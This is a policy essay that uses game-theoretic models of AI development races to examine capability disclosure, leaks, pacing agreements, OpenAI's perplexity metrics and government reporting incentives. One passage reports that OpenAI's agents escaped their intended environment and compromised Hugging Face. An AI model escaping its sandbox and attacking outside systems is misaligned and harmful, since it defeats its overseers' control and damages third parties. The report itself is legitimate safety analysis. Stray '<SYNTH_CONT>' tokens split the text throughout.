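Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Developers that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are evenly matched cut safety to win. How much safety evenly matched developers cut depends on m. They take full precautions when m is 2, because cutting corners would barely change their chances, and almost none when m is 20.

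Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m), or how reliably the better performer wins, is high. With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the two conditions are equally risky when m is about 6. Public knowledge is safer below that value and private knowledge is safer above it, though sometimes only slightly. If the better performer is certain to win, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both conditions.

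Openness improves faster as m falls because public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous when rivals are nearly level, and nearly level rivals respond most to a change in m. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak developers that don't know whether they are losing and so keep taking risks even when doing so helps less.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where researchers don't know which ideas will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one. By that standard, the same company could be in a quite decisive race to train larger versions of today's models and a less decisive race that depends on an undiscovered method.

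The basic model also assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the risk rises in all three conditions. Each developer then benefits less from its own precautions, and the loser, usually the more reckless of the two, adds to the danger. This version is closer to AI, where a company in second place may still have a model that can break into networks.

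### Evidence from past races and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans. They couldn't check the claim, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Mistaken fear of a German bomb had similarly driven the American nuclear programme.

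In October 1957 the Soviet Union, which was only slightly ahead of the United States, publicly demonstrated its capability by launching the Sputnik satellite. The United States revived a delayed satellite project, failed in a test launch in December and reached orbit in January. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty against building such weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

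The cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it. A country's missile count also measures how fast it is going, not how much safety work it has skipped. The missile race does show that an unverified claim can have the opposite effect from a verified one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that people may compete harder when they fall behind, contrary to the models' most reassuring prediction, that competition eases when the gap is wide. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but could cost them their winnings. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80 percent higher after the opponent had done so. Players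 who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

These results need caution. The experimenters planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, but people behaved no differently when the maximum was 90 percent instead of 60. They analysed the effects of position and the opponent's last move only afterwards, and the effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both. Still, a player who is behind in a race with many rounds has time to catch up, which the one-shot models rule out.

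### The suicide region

In the cases discussed so far, news about a rival changes behaviour because it reveals who is ahead. It could also reveal that the technology is more dangerous than anyone thought. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, news of greater danger barely slows the race because of how the payoffs are set.

Suppose two players are close to deploying an AI system. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the first to deploy (the leader) gets a prize, V, and the other (the follower) gets nothing. If it fails, both lose D in the resulting disaster. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both, so leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

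Suppose π is 80 percent, I is 8 and D is 100. Leading is better than following if the prize is above 10, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is above 35. The suicide region lies between those values. There, each player deploys at an expected loss to avoid being second. With a prize of 30, the leader expects −4 and the follower −20. If D doubles to 200, the leader expects −24 and the follower −40. The leader is still 16 better off than the follower, so the race continues, and the suicide region extends to a prize of 60.

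The same payoffs show how a warning can speed up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own system would succeed 80 percent of the time and its rival's 75 percent. Each then believes that going first also reduces everyone's risk of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 5 when D is 100. It will now deploy for any prize above 3.75. If a frightening incident convinces both players that D is 200, the reduction is worth 10, and each would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

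The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does and both get 0. With a prize of 30 and D at 100, waiting has an expected payoff of −20q, so the player should deploy only if q is above 20 percent. If D is 200, it should deploy only if q is above 60 percent. Greater danger now favors waiting, because waiting may prevent the disaster altogether. The original result differs from the RAND model's because players in the RAND model choose whether to start racing, while players in this model assume that the race is already under way.

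Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses a race in which the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. A player that is more careful than a rival can relax its precautions without adding to the danger, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. But when all players are equally careful, anyone who relaxes raises the risk for everyone, including itself, so some restraint can be an equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, and it is the only one if looser precautions bring a large enough competitive advantage.

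The suicide region also shrinks if coming second is worth something. In the example with D at 100, it disappears when the follower gets about 42 percent of the prize. Companies selling AI models may be closer to that level than states seeking military dominance, because a company can still find customers if it releases a similar product a few months later.

A warning may also change π instead of D. If tests show that deployment would succeed only 40 percent of the time rather than 80, the prize needed to make leading the better choice doubles from 10 to 20. A report that a model is hard to control could therefore slow rivals even when a report about the scale of the possible damage wouldn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves when the danger is high, but hidden capabilities and the lag before deployment reveals them to outsiders make pacing harder to sustain.

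### How a confidential report could reach rivals

A government can't prepare for a new capability without telling some people about it or changing what it does. Rivals could learn of a report in at least four ways:

- Officials, contractors or legislators who have read it may talk to journalists, or later work for a competitor.
- An agency that wants to buy defences against the capability has to describe what it needs, and the bidders may include rival developers.
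- Export rules have to specify what companies may not sell abroad. A new restriction on models that can break into networks unaided would suggest that one exists.
- A foreign state may steal the report. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

If leaks and espionage each had a 10 percent chance of exposing the report, and procurement and export rules each had a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them exposed it would be about 27 percent, assuming the four were independent.

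A rival that sees a purchase notice or an export rule mostly learns that the capability is achievable. A stolen report could also show the rival how capable the model is and, if the developer included the method, how to build one. Developers therefore have a strong reason to leave the method out of the report.

### When a leak lowers the risk and when it raises it

This example uses two developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, again with μ = 2 and e = 1. The one that reports to the government has a capability of 1.5. If neither can see the other's capability, the reporting developer sets its safety at 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk of disaster. The table shows what happens if a leak reveals each developer's capability to the other, or if only the rival learns the reporting developer's capability, as it might through espionage.

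| Rival's capability | Risk with no leak | Risk if both learn | Risk if only the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 30% | 95% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 90% | 35% |

When both developers learn each other's capability, a leak lowers the risk of disaster if the rival has less than half of the developer's capability and raises it otherwise. If the rival's capability could only be 0.3 or 1.4, a leak would lower the average risk as long as the chance of 1.4 was below 28 percent. If the two figures were equally likely, a leak would raise the average risk from 25 to 45 percent. A report with a 27 percent chance of leaking would then add about five percentage points to the risk, and would be justified only if the benefit of the lead time it gave the government outweighed that increase.

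In the last column, the developer doesn't know about the leak, so it carries on as before with a score of 0.75. A rival at 0.3 can't beat that even with no precautions, while a rival at 1.4 can beat it by cutting its precautions slightly. A rival at 0.8 has to give up nearly all its precautions to win, and it does so when enmity is at its maximum. When enmity is 0.5, the same rival would rather let the developer win safely. Theft by a hostile state is therefore much more dangerous than gossip that reaches another company in the same city, even if both learn the same thing.

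A leaked method can narrow a safe gap in capability to a dangerous one. If it raised the rival's capability from 0.3 to 1.3 and both developers knew, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 80 percent.

All these figures assume that the better performer always wins. In a less decisive race, a leak matters less when developers are equally capable, and if m is 2 or below, equal rivals take full precautions even when they know everything. A leak is therefore most dangerous when a race is close, decisive and bitter. The developer often can't tell whether the race is close, because its report exposes its own position without revealing its rival's.

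In practice, a leak may overstate what the developer has. A competitor that believes the rumour may think it is further behind than it is and rush to catch up, as the United States did after Khrushchev's boast. After a leak, the developer and the government might do better to confirm an accurate version than to refuse to comment, if the developer really is well ahead and the details don't help anyone copy the model.

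## Hidden capabilities and agreements to slow down

In most of the race models so far, each developer chooses once how careful to be. Real developers can watch each other and respond, so they could agree to slow down and threaten to resume racing if anyone cheats. That threat deters cheating only if the others find out in time, and a company can keep its newest models to itself for months.

The heads of two leading developers have said they would like such an agreement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard. Their later paper, *Cooperating against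 Catastrophe*, deals most directly with hidden capabilities.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed, g. A firm races if it moves at speed 1 and pauses if it moves at speed 0. Two firms with equal capability pace if they move along the threshold together at speed g.

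While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at rate λ. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold rises to that firm's capability level.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

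When two firms are level and both pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the hazard λ. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. These two quantities are the cutoffs between Fudenberg and Koh's three regimes. The last column gives the cutoffs when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | What is stable | Example |
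|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Only pacing | Above 1 |

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the relevant figure is the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the growing hazard.

Suppose r = 3 and the hazard is a constant 0.8 anywhere above the threshold. This illustrative case isn't in the paper, but its figures are calculated with the paper's formulas. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40 times a firm's initial rate of profit. Racing together is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ), or 0.36, so both firms would rather pace. But a firm whose rival will race regardless should race too, because slowing down would reduce its profit growth by 1 to avoid a hazard of only 0.8.

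Faster safety research makes an agreement easier because developers lose less by slowing down. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and with a hazard of 0.8 only pacing is stable.

Pacing also has to start early. In the example, once two firms that are level are more than about 0.05 above the threshold, both do better by racing on than by pausing until safety catches up. They would cover that distance by racing for a tenth of a time unit, so an early warning could allow an agreement that would be in neither firm's interest a little later.

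The firms in this model care only about their own profits. With a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.42 to each of them and pacing 0.40, so both are content to race no matter how much the public could lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the public's losses into account.

### Racing in secret

The paper then adds a deployment lag, L, which is how long a model exists inside a firm before outsiders can observe it. The model produces no earnings and poses no danger to anyone until the firm deploys it.

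Suppose two firms have agreed to pace and one secretly races. For a time L, its rival sees only models from before the cheating began, so it keeps pacing. The cheat pulls ahead at a speed of 1 − g and builds a lead of L(1 − g). When the rival sees the faster progress, it starts racing too. Both firms then move at the same speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

With a constant hazard, the paper's formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

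B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term is what the cheat earns from its secretly developed models while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns once both are racing. In the example, a is 2.3 and b is 2.8.

| Deployment lag (L) | Lead when the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.400 |
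| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.386 | 0.400 |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Pacing can survive a lag of at most L*, about 0.35 time units. A lead of that size would raise a cheating firm's profits about 19 percent above what it would earn in a level race. If the lag is longer, each firm would cheat even if it were certain that the other was keeping its word. The agreement can hold if the lag is shorter, but both firms racing is also an equilibrium, so they still have to trust each other enough to start.

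L*, the longest lag that pacing can survive, rises from 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Below a hazard of 0.5, even instant observation can't sustain pacing. Once the hazard reaches 1, pacing can survive any lag, because neither firm wants to pass the threshold even in secret. Hidden capabilities therefore matter most when the hazard is moderate, between 0.5 and 1.

These time units shouldn't be converted into months. The model requires firms to discount future profits faster than a level race would increase them. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, they would have to discount the future at more than 69 percent a year, which few companies do. The finding that secrecy undermines agreements is more reliable than any particular value of L*.

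### Whether revealing progress would help

Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Firms could do this by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with standing access to a developer's internal models. They cite METR, which tests frontier models, as an example. In the numerical example, if evaluators let each firm learn of the other's progress after a delay of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the value of cheating would fall from 0.410 to 0.373, and pacing would become sustainable.

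In Fudenberg and Koh's model, continued observation deters cheating, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do, so they use information only to decide how hard to compete. The two findings are compatible in practice, because an evaluator could confirm that a company was within an agreed limit without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

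The benefit depends on both firms revealing their progress. Suppose one firm gives evaluators access, so its rival would detect any cheating after 0.1 time units, while the rival's cheating would stay hidden for 0.5. The rival's payoff is 0.410 if it cheats and 0.400 if it slows down, so it cheats. The open firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to slow down either. It would do better to offer access only if its rival does the same.

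If a developer reports a dangerous capability only to its home government, its rivals learn of its progress no sooner than they would have without the report. A confidential report can give the government time to prepare, but it doesn't support an agreement between companies unless the government also tells the rivals whether everyone is complying, or punishes cheating itself. An evaluator's findings don't support an agreement either if they never leave the company.

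Both firms in the model know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. Real firms may disagree. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.4 and the other thinks it is 0.8, the first would rather race, and monitoring won't change that. A warning with evidence of a dangerous capability might, if it convinced the first firm that the hazard was 0.8.

The model also assumes that firms' observations are delayed but always accurate. In the equilibrium that supports pacing, any departure from the agreed path sets off a permanent race. If evaluators raised a false alarm once every two time units on average, pacing would be worth only 0.393 in the example, and L* would fall from 0.35 to about 0.29.

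An honest developer could set off the same reaction. Training sometimes produces a more capable model than anyone expected, and a developer that reports such a model might appear to have cheated. If its rivals responded by racing, the agreement would discourage the warnings that governments need. To work, the agreement would have to treat a promptly reported surprise differently from concealment, perhaps by requiring the developer to pause until its rivals caught up or the safety threshold rose to the model's level.

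The model has only two firms. If they agreed to slow down and a third firm raced ahead of both, they would lose profits without making anybody safer, because the danger depends on the most capable firm. The third firm could be a careless domestic competitor or a company abroad.

Internal models can do harm before they are deployed. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its development in response. If internal models are dangerous, a company has less reason to race in secret, because it faces some of the risk before it earns anything from them. The public also has more reason to want evaluators inside the company, since a model may do harm before any rival or regulator has seen it.

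### When faster detection makes stopping harder

The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason for caution about monitoring. In its model, two firms race, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both have stopped. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

If each firm can see without delay that its rival has stopped, the firms never go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. With a delay, the first firm to stop loses ground until its rival notices. In the version with a constant hazard, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα), which is 15 time units with the paper's values of r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, although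 both firms would prefer that they both stop.

If the monitoring delay is shorter and each firm knows the other is rational, both eventually stop. But each would rather the other stopped first, so they overshoot the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast enough monitoring, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

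The paper then supposes that a firm might never stop, whatever its rival does. The table uses the same figures and assumes that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Payoffs are multiples of the current rate of profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Average delay | Stop on an agreed date | Race until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first | Never stop |
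|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The first two columns apply when a rival willing to stop will do so on the agreed date, and the third applies when it will stop only after noticing that the other firm has stopped.

When the average delay is 4, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop on the agreed date does better to stop then too (1.51 against 1.42), because waiting for proof would mean racing on, and risking disaster, for too long. When the delay is 1, waiting for proof becomes the better choice (1.65 against 1.51). Both firms therefore wait, and neither will stop first because that is worth 1.07, less than the 1.18 from never stopping, so the agreement collapses. When the delay is 0.25, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly, and stopping first becomes better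 than racing forever.

At this level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3. Better monitoring that cut the delay from 4 to 1 would therefore make matters worse, and only a much larger cut would help.

That dangerous range exists only because trust is so low. With the same figures, it disappears if each firm thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The model also assumes that stopping is permanent. A real company that paused could start again if its rival didn't follow, so going first is less risky than in the model. Still, companies that deeply distrust each other would do better to begin an agreement with fast monitoring than to start with slow monitoring and improve it gradually.

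### Publishing the findings themselves

An evaluator can report a developer's progress without revealing its methods. Instant publication, which slows labs in Gan's model, would reveal the methods too.

Each lab in the model decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research. If it puts in less, it reaches the most advanced AI later, but safety research has more time. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the total risk built up over the whole period) by enough to compensate.

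In Gan's calibration with three labs, under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month's delay for a 0.25 percent reduction in hazard, which equals the monthly discount rate. A lab choosing for itself bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so it would need a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 percent. Arriving earlier also improves its chance of becoming the market leader, which adds another 7.5 percent to the reduction it needs, for a total of about 8.3 percent.

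If every lab publishes instantly, both of these additions disappear. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. One lab's research also moves the industry forward only a third as much as the same effort by all three would, so its gain from arriving sooner shrinks by the same proportion as its share of the hazard. The labs are then willing to slow down for 0.25 percent, as they would be under a common rule.

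| Three labs | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No contest for the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule or instant publication** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The coordinated pace is close to a complete halt, partly because labs in the model earn no revenue from customers along the way, which leaves out much of what they would lose by slowing down. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best pace would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent risk. If the assumed risk from racing were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent.

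Late or incomplete publication would bring back part of the incentive to race. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, a lab that published six months late could raise its chance of beating two equally advanced rivals from 33 to 44 percent. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing anything themselves.

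Published methods would also reach attackers. Fudenberg and Koh's form of openness avoids most of that problem because rivals learn only how advanced a model is.

Gan is also more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. If one lab cuts its capability research to the coordinated level of 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

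Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can hold without outside enforcement because the firms in their model can respond to cheating. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and sticks to it, so no lab can punish another for breaking its pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic, since real companies react to each other's releases. But Gan adds that even if everyone appears to comply, a lab can improve its odds by advancing in secret.

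### What developers have offered

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI. Judging by the models, this was a sensible request, because if developers can't observe each other's progress, even those that want to slow down may be unable to sustain an agreement.

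Amodei called for slower development and outside evaluation in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hassabis, Musk and Altman soon voiced support for slowing down. Such statements are easy to make, but in an assurance game they can still be useful if they raise each company's estimate of the chance that the others would join in. Accepting outside evaluation demands more of a company and, unlike a public endorsement, makes secret racing harder if the evaluator has standing access. The evaluator would still need permission to report its findings to somebody who could act on them.

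Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who fear regulatory capture. Their model gives that fear some support. In the example, both firms earn more over time by pacing, and the model leaves out what customers lose when better products arrive later. An agreement to limit dangerous capabilities could become a way to limit competition, so outsiders need to be able to check which capabilities it restricts and why.

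Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has revealed the most about a company's progress. In a September essay quoted by Axios, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". In October, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman explained to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. On November 22, Pachocki published internal measurements of OpenAI's models and asked developers to agree on common limits.

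The measurements are log-perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, before the training that turns it into a finished product. Lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the point when models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

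Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he gives the example of an alternative to monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. He expects new capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, but it could still work as a focal point if every company could see when another had crossed it.

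OpenAI revealed how far it had got, including the score of an unreleased internal model, but not how to get there. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Because it put OpenAI at a disadvantage, the disclosure is more credible than a statement of support.

It is much weaker at detecting cheating. OpenAI measured the scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Companies also use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. An embedded evaluator could help by running the same test inside each company.

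Perplexity also misses progress made after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite nearly three years of improvement in reasoning and later training. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a much more capable model. But a METR employee whom thezvi quotes thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

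Companies could also manipulate the score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so appear less advanced than it is. They support a limit on perplexity as one part of a wider system but think other pacing proposals are better. Pachocki himself recognises most of these difficulties and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

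For now, OpenAI's openness is one-sided. Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other labs, and Exame notes that the essay announced neither an agreement nor a rule. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, doesn't limit the speed of AI development either. OpenAI's rivals know more about its progress than it knows about theirs, so they could race in secret more easily than OpenAI could.

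Secrecy may also become more damaging if AI starts to speed up its own development. Pachocki thinks AI could discover ways to improve the first stage of training as early as 2027, and that models might then advance faster than the techniques for supervising them. If developers' maximum speed doubled, a company that hid its models for three months could gain at least twice the lead it could before. Visits from evaluators every few months might be adequate at today's pace but too infrequent if development sped up that much.

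## What a government may do with the information, and rules that make reporting pay

An agreement between developers is easier to sustain if somebody can punish cheating, and a government has the power to do that. But a government also has its own aims. Once officials know about a dangerous capability, they can use the information in ways the developer never agreed to, and a developer that expects this may not report the capability.

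### Five things officials might do

A developer whose model can break into defended networks hopes that officials will use its report to prepare defences. But they might also restrict the model, use the capability to attack somebody, help a rival match it, or leak the report.

The developer may face restrictions even if its report helps prevent attacks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which a report of a hacking capability greatly reduces successful attacks on American infrastructure, and policymakers also impose new security requirements on American developers.

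Intelligence agencies already keep some software flaws secret, so they have reason to value a report about a model that could find many more. Hospitals can't fix a flaw that an agency keeps secret, so a report that goes to intelligence agencies instead of engineers may give defenders no lead time.

A government may also prefer one company to another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that relations with a leading developer can deteriorate, and officials could describe the developer's discovery to a competitor they would rather buy from.

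Suppose the developer gets 0 by staying silent and expects the following if it reports.

| Government's response | Probability | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Only prepares defences** | 60% | 2 |
| **Restricts the developer** | 20% | −6 |
| **Uses the capability for attack** | 10% | −1 |
| **Helps a rival catch up** | 5% | −8 |
| **Leaks the report** | 5% | −5 |

The average payoff from reporting is −0.75, so the developer stays silent even though the response it hopes for is by far the most likely. If restrictions applied to every company with a similar model, the developer wouldn't fall behind its rivals, and its loss from the restrictions might be 2 instead of 6. The average payoff would then be just above zero, and the developer would report.

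### Promises that are hard to keep

Officials could promise not to punish a developer that comes forward, but they would get the information before they had to keep the promise.

Suppose a government promises not to restrict a developer that reports a dangerous capability. An honest report is worth 6 to the government if it keeps the promise and 8 if it breaks it. The developer gets 3 if the government keeps the promise and −6 if it doesn't. If the developer stays silent, both get 0. Once the government has the report, it does better by breaking the promise. The developer can foresee this, so it stays silent, even though both would gain from a report and a kept promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. With these payoffs, the developer should report only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the government will keep its promise.

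A government that wants more reports has a reason to keep its promise. If it breaks the promise, it gains 2 now but receives no more reports, each of which would have been worth 6. If it values each year at 90 percent of the one before, it should keep its promise when the chance of another report in any given year is above about 4 percent. But officials who expect to leave after one more year should keep it only if that chance is above 37 percent.

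Concern for its reputation is least likely to make a government keep its promise when a capability is most dangerous. If seizing a model were worth 60 more to the government than leaving it alone, the government would gain by seizing it even if it lost a guaranteed report every year, worth 54 in total. Developers therefore have the least reason to trust the promise when they discover the capabilities that officials need to hear about most.

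The official who makes the promise may also lack the authority to keep it. A testing institute can't bind a court, a spy agency or the next president. The developer can protect itself a little by handing over a few at a time the flaws its model has found, since a government that broke the promise wouldn't get the rest. This slows the repairs, and it works only while both sides expect more flaws to be handed over.

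### The ratchet effect

A developer may worry less about one report than about what officials will demand after it. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a similar problem. A planner sets terms for a firm, learns from the firm's performance how efficient it is, and then sets new terms. The ratchet effect arises because a factory manager who beats this year's target can expect a higher one next year, so an efficient factory may produce less than it could.

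Suppose a government wants developers to test every new model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, and rewards those that do. Thorough testing costs some developers 2 a year and others 5. The government would pay up to 6, but it doesn't know which developers have the lower cost.

In the second year, the government offers 2 to a developer it knows can test cheaply, which leaves that developer with no gain, and 5 to one it believes tests expensively. A cheap tester that has hidden its ability would gain 3 that year. To persuade it to reveal itself in the first year, the government has to offer at least 5. The expensive testers accept that offer too, so the government doesn't learn which developers can test cheaply.

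If the government could commit to paying 3 in both years, the cheap testers would accept and gain 1 each year. But in the second year it would be tempted to cut the payment to 2. Similarly, officials may require ten test results next year from a developer that volunteers ten this year, but only two from a rival that volunteers two. Setting the same requirement for everyone, for several years at a time, weakens this effect because the number of results a developer volunteers no longer determines how many it must provide next.

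### Secrecy shared with one government

Some people object to confidential reports because if only the developer and a few officials know about a capability, nobody else can object to how they use it. A model that can break into defended networks, for example, could be used against journalists, judges and opposition parties as well as foreign armies. Because the company depends on the government's goodwill and the government depends on the company's model, each has a reason to keep quiet about what the other does.

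*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues for rapid disclosure to home governments. It accepts that the spread of AI capabilities might be beneficial if it reduced the concentration of power, but advises caution about models that could rapidly improve enough to cause extreme catastrophes, at least until society has shown that it can withstand such attacks.

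The argument is a good reason to doubt that developers should report secretly to a single agency, but silence doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves the capability with a company that nobody elected. Publication would let outsiders object, but it would also inform attackers.

A better answer is to widen the group gradually. The developer could report to two agencies with different duties, and the government could tell a legislative committee that includes the opposition. If each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with five people and 18 percent with 20. Each addition therefore carries some risk, so an opposition legislator or a judge is a better choice than another official from the same agency. The government could also fix a date for publication, such as six months after the first repairs.

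The objection is stronger for some capabilities than for others. A government could use a hacking model every day to watch its own citizens, but a model that helps make a biological weapon would give it much less control over them.

### When reporting costs less than silence

A legal penalty for silence can make reporting worthwhile even if the developer doesn't fully trust the government. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the basic condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Someone who has broken a rule will report it if the loss from reporting is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

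Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $100 million, so silence costs it $10 million on average. If the fine for companies that confess is $9 million, they will confess. This rule deters wrongdoing almost as well as the original fine alone, and investigators can concentrate on the companies that haven't come forward.

The main cost of reporting for an AI developer is probably delay. Suppose a developer has revenue of $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a month, and its report postpones a release by a month. If the delay reduces that month's revenue by 5 percent, reporting costs the developer $125 million.

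The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the maximum for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

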